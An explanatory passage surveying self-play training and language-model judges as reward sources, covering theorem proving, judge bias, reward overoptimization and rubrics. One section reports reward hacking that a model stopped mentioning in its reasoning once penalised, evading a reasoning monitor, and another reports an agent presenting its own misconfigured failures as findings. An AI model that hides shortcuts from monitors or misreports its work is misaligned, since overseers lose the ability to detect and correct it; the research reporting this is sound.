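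Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered more. When the proposer had neither an unsolved theorem nor the guide, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. The method did better with a proposer that saw the unsolved theorems but did not learn, though the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem this proposer wrote.

The solver can also stop the proposer from learning. With another common training method, the solver's attempts at a theorem became almost identical, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. Nearly all problems then gave the proposer no reward, much as questions in *DAPO* stop contributing to training when the answers are all right or all wrong.

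After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. This doesn't show that the smaller model is a better prover, because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem while training on the same theorems, and its total included every theorem it had proved at any point. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a more informative comparison. It left 1,346 theorems unproved, and self-play proved almost a tenth of those, although the self-play run was twice as long.

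Bailey and colleagues also shaped the guide with their own judgement. They read the problems from a long trial run, noted the flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. They expect that harder theorems will need a guide that learns what makes a problem useful.

### Learning from nothing but programs

All of these language models were trained on an enormous amount of human text before they began to set problems. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, skipped this training and started two small networks from random parameters. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language, and a fixed interpreter runs them. The other, the learner, predicts each byte of the output from the bytes before it. Every program runs, and the language can express any computation.

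The generator's reward compares the direction in which a new sequence would change the learner's parameters with the direction in which those parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. A sequence that the learner has mastered causes almost no change, and random bytes cause changes in no consistent direction, so both get little reward. A sequence that extends a pattern the learner has been learning gets a lot. Rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard to predict as possible and contain nothing to learn.

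The generator discovered a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Writing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner became able to pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples without any change to its parameters.

Cowsik and colleagues then measured how well the learner predicted real text, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. As they increased the computation $C$, the loss followed a curve of the form

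$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the level at which the loss would stop falling. For text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25 per cent of the loss above $E$. Earlier studies of models trained on natural text found values between about 0.05 and 0.10. Training on randomly written programs improved the loss much more slowly, so the generator's choices clearly helped.

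The exponent describes how fast the loss approaches $E$, not how low $E$ is. $E$ includes everything that a model can learn only from the world and not from program output, such as which city is the capital of France, so a similar exponent does not mean that self-play can replace text. Artificial data built from grammars gave better results on text and code but worse results on images and sound. Cowsik and colleagues also used real text and DNA to choose the training settings. Their largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the curve continues at the size of current language models.

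Self-play also reduced the real data a 24-million-parameter model needed to finish training, from 588 million to 421 million tokens for images and from 496 million to 320 million for audio. However, its early advantage over a model trained from scratch had nearly disappeared by the end of training, and these figures exclude the computation used for self-play.

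## When is a language model's verdict good enough to be the reward?

In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment, the guide was a language model whose ratings had no outside check. A language model's verdict is often the whole reward for essays, advice and research plans, because no interpreter or proof checker can assess such work. Training on these verdicts improves a generator only if the judge identifies good answers more reliably than the generator produces them.

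Suppose a share $p$ of the generator's answers are right, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)\,b}$$

If 30 per cent of a generator's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, then 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66 per cent, of the accepted answers are right. A generator that learned to write only answers like the accepted ones would more than double its accuracy. But if the judge shares the generator's mistakes and accepts 70 per cent of the wrong answers, only 36 per cent of the accepted answers are right. Testing the two judges only on right answers would not reveal this difference, because both accept 90 per cent of them.

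### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the accuracy a model gains by using its own verdicts to choose which of its answers to count. In the example, the gap is about 36 points with the first judge and 6 with the second.

The table shows some of the results for Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The figures are relative gaps in per cent. A negative figure means that relying on the model's own verdicts made its answers worse.

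| Parameters | Immediate verdict | Reasoning, then yes or no | Reasoning, then a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's immediate verdicts were the most useful in the table, but the 14-billion-parameter model's did harm. Verdicts given after reasoning were more consistent. A developer can't assume that a larger model will judge its own work better, so the gap has to be measured for each model and way of checking.

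Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On sudoku, only the largest models they tested had a substantial gap, even though a filled-in puzzle is much easier to check than to solve. Designing experiments may also have almost no gap. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and judged their own proposals. They were worse at judging than at proposing.

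The gap also shrinks as a model learns from its own verdicts. Song and colleagues found that the gains usually ran out after two or three rounds. The example shows why. If the generator learns to write only answers that the judge accepts, the judge accepts all of the remaining 34 per cent of wrong answers, so asking it again removes none of them.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

Many language models rate their own text too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues built pairs of equally good answers, so any consistent preference a judge showed for its own answer had to be bias. Across 20 models, the more capable judges were no less biased, and sometimes more so. One explanation is that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, which includes their own.

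The bias can extend to related models. Developers often train a new model on text from an existing one. If the existing model later acts as judge, it tends to favour the style the new model learned from it. Few developers disclose their training data, so outsiders can rarely detect this.

Favouring one of two equal answers does little damage by itself, but it matters more when the other answer is better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, models preferred their own output to better human work. The bias was weaker in Garg (2026), *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, where judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

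Using a different model as judge seems to help. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, rewarded a generator for writing text that a frozen second model found probable. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on general instructions, and two stronger models compared its answers with those of the untrained version:

| Frozen model that supplied the reward | Win rate over the untrained generator |
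|---|---|
| A model with random parameters | 55.8% |
| A copy of the generator | 63.0% |
| A Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters | 70.0% |

Gorbett and Shirazi explain that a copy can only favour outputs to which the generator already assigns high probability. But the Gemma model was also much larger, so the table does not separate the effect of independence from that of ability. Other runs suggest both matter. A Qwen judge three times the generator's size brought no further gain, and the smallest Gemma judge did worst of all the trained judges. Neither kind of judge checks whether an answer is true. A generator trained for longer might just learn to write like Gemma, and these experiments were too short to rule that out.

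### Can a model correct its own answers?

Language models can become less accurate when they review their own answers, which suggests that they can't reliably find their own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to solve school word problems, review their solutions and answer again, with no hint about which answers were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89.0 per cent after a second. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9 to 74.7 per cent over two reviews.

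Earlier studies had reported gains partly because they used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3 per cent. Much of the improvement came from the known answers, because a model that reviews only its wrong answers can't make a right one wrong.

Language models can be trained to correct their own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Aviral Kumar and colleagues (2024) started with a Gemini model whose accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent when it revised its answers. After training, its accuracy was 60.0 per cent on first answers and 64.4 per cent on revised ones. The reward was based on known answers, so the model relied on an outside check to learn which revisions were worth making.

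Much stronger models still misjudge their own work when nothing corrects them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, asked GPT-6 Astra to carry out a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that misunderstood the failures in the same way would have rewarded the report.

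### What happens when training pushes a score too far

A judge can perform well on ordinary answers and still fail as a reward, because training changes the answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People could not have rated enough answers for the experiment, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a generator to raise a small model's score and tracked how the large model scored the generator's answers.

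The small model's score kept rising. True quality rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of how far the generator had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

The simplest way to apply pressure is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. The divergence is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and true quality follows

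$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Picking the best of 16 answers gives $d = 1.35$ and improves quality by 0.90. The improvement peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, even though the reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve is $d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

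Quality falls when the reward model is less accurate on unusual answers, because high scores then increasingly come from its mistakes. Errors in the score would not be enough to cause this fall. If quality and error were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, an answer that scored two points above average would, on average, be one point better. Half of the apparent gain would be false, but higher scores would still mean better answers on average.

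Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not improve quality at a given distance from that model. The penalty worked much like stopping early, and a developer still needs some measure of true quality to know when to stop.

Language models that write out a verdict have the same problem, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found when their judge worked without a critic. Generators can also get a favorable verdict with text that influences the judge without improving the answer.

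### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a shortcut that its final answer does not. If a judge reads the reasoning and penalises any sign of a shortcut, the model can learn to stop taking shortcuts, or to keep taking them without mentioning them.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes an accidental test in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

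Someone monitoring the reasoning would therefore have missed about one hack in nine at first and more than one in three later, while seeing fewer open references to hacking. In a comparable run whose penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though the comparison involves only two small runs. OpenAI researchers had deliberately produced a similar effect in 2025. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

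### When author and judge are the same model

A model that supplies its own reward needs no second model, and its judgement might improve along with its answers. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), using Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters:

1. The model learns from a few thousand human-written answers and from examples of how to grade an answer.
2. It writes four answers to each new prompt and grades each one from 0 to 5.
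3. It learns by DPO to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one.
4. The improved model repeats steps 2 and 3.

GPT-4 judged the model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9 per cent of the comparisons before training on its own grades, 15.4 after one round and 20.4 after two. Agreement between its grades and human rankings of answers also rose, from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent. But the average answer more than doubled in length, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and model judges tend to favour long answers. The human examples in step 1 also gave the model a standard to start from.

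In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed almost all such guidance. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered questions about itself and about moral dilemmas, then rated its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. These ratings served as the reward for the answers. Training rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number. Even so, each update that changed the answers could also change the ratings, because the same parameters produced both.

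Zhong ran this 60 times, with two versions of the request for a rating. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the results varied widely. Some models wrote that they had feelings, one wrote as a loyal party member, and others produced strings of hyphenated words or praise for their own answers. The starting model always identified itself as Qwen, while the trained versions gave names ranging from Llama 3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

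Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and some of the claims about feelings came from models that answered "yes" to almost anything. Still, the runs varied, and they should have become more alike if the rewards had reflected a stable standard of quality. Instead, chance differences early in training apparently grew, because nothing outside the model favoured one direction over another.

### Judging research proposals

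Verdicts are hardest when experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident.

Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model's score is only about two standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

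A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time may still be useful as a reward. Random errors would average out over many proposals, and training would slowly favour the better ones. But if the judge consistently preferred, say, ambitious proposals to feasible ones, the generator would learn to write ambitious proposals. The percentage alone does not show which kind of error a judge makes.

*TIGER* (2026) provides some evidence that models' taste differs consistently from people's. It trained several judges, each on a different source's ratings of research ideas. Two judges, each trained on one human researcher's ratings, predicted that researcher's preferences 77 and 80 per cent of the time, and the other researcher's about 75 per cent of the time. A judge trained on the ratings of Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicted Gemini 3.7's preferences 91 per cent of the time, but the two researchers'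 only 54 and 46 per cent of the time.

Models make much better research decisions when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent runs them and reports back. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Improving a design with feedback is a different skill from choosing between untested proposals, so the results of the two tests don't conflict. The difference matters for training because a model's judgement can be corrected with measured results, which a proposal doesn't provide until someone carries it out.

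### Written rubrics

Judges become more reliable when they answer narrower questions. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight. If $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets item $i$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for plain language. An answer with only the advice earns 5/8 = 0.63, while a plainly worded answer that asks about the pain's duration but omits the advice earns 3/8 = 0.38. A judge asked for one overall grade might score the second answer higher.

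In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained generators this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, their best version scored up to about 30 per cent higher than a generator trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall grade. Rubrics also helped judges, especially smaller ones, agree with people. Yang and colleagues found that scoring several aspects separately reduced self-preference by about 31.5 per cent on average, so most of the bias remained.

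A rubric covers only what its author thought of, and a total score can hide a serious failure. Epoch AI grades models on the items it would use for its own employees, and the two leading models in October 2026 met 65 per cent of them on average. Hong and colleagues point out that the work on every one of those tasks would still have needed revision or been rejected outright, and that models may be collecting points mainly on the easier items. A generator trained on such a total could also collect its reward mainly from the easier items. Developers can respond by making essential items compulsory, so that an answer that misses any of them earns nothing.

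### Several judges

If nine judges each pick the better answer 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 73 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time when they all make the same errors. The *TIGER* results suggest that errors by judges from different companies can be far from independent.

Combining judges works better when the more accurate ones count for more. *Weaver* (Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) estimates the accuracy of many imperfect judges and reward models, largely from how often each agrees with the others, and weights their scores accordingly. It uses the combined score to choose among repeated answers from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The chosen answers were right 87.7 per cent of the time on average, about as often as those of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. However, choosing among finished answers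 is an easier test for the judges than training, because the generator never adapts to them.

### Judges that keep learning

A judge can also learn from the generator's latest answers, as RLAC's adapting critic did. It needs a training signal, which for *DeepSeekMath-V2* came from experts and then from repeated checks by a meta-verifier. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes using problems with checkable results as another source. The model ranks its own answers to open-ended questions using rubrics, and the judge also learns from fresh answers to the checkable problems throughout training. The developers expect this to keep its judgement sound on questions that no program can check, but acknowledge that their rubrics may favour confident answers where caution would be better.

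SpyRL instead gives the judges a question with a known answer. *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the method as a game. Several players write a summary or story from the same material, but one of them, the spy, sees a version with important parts missing. The players then read all the texts and vote on who the spy is. The program can check each vote against the spy's actual identity and reward the correct ones. A writer loses reward for each vote against it, which favours complete and coherent texts. Training alternates between writing and detection so that neither skill gets too far ahead of the other.

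Ten doctoral students compared 400 pieces of creative writing without knowing which model had produced them. On two sets of writing prompts, they preferred SpyRL's texts to the untrained model's 80 and 85 per cent of the time, and to *R-Zero*'s about 80 per cent. The known answer only identifies who had incomplete material, so a dull story could escape suspicion if nothing seemed to be missing. The students' ratings are therefore the stronger evidence that the writing improved.
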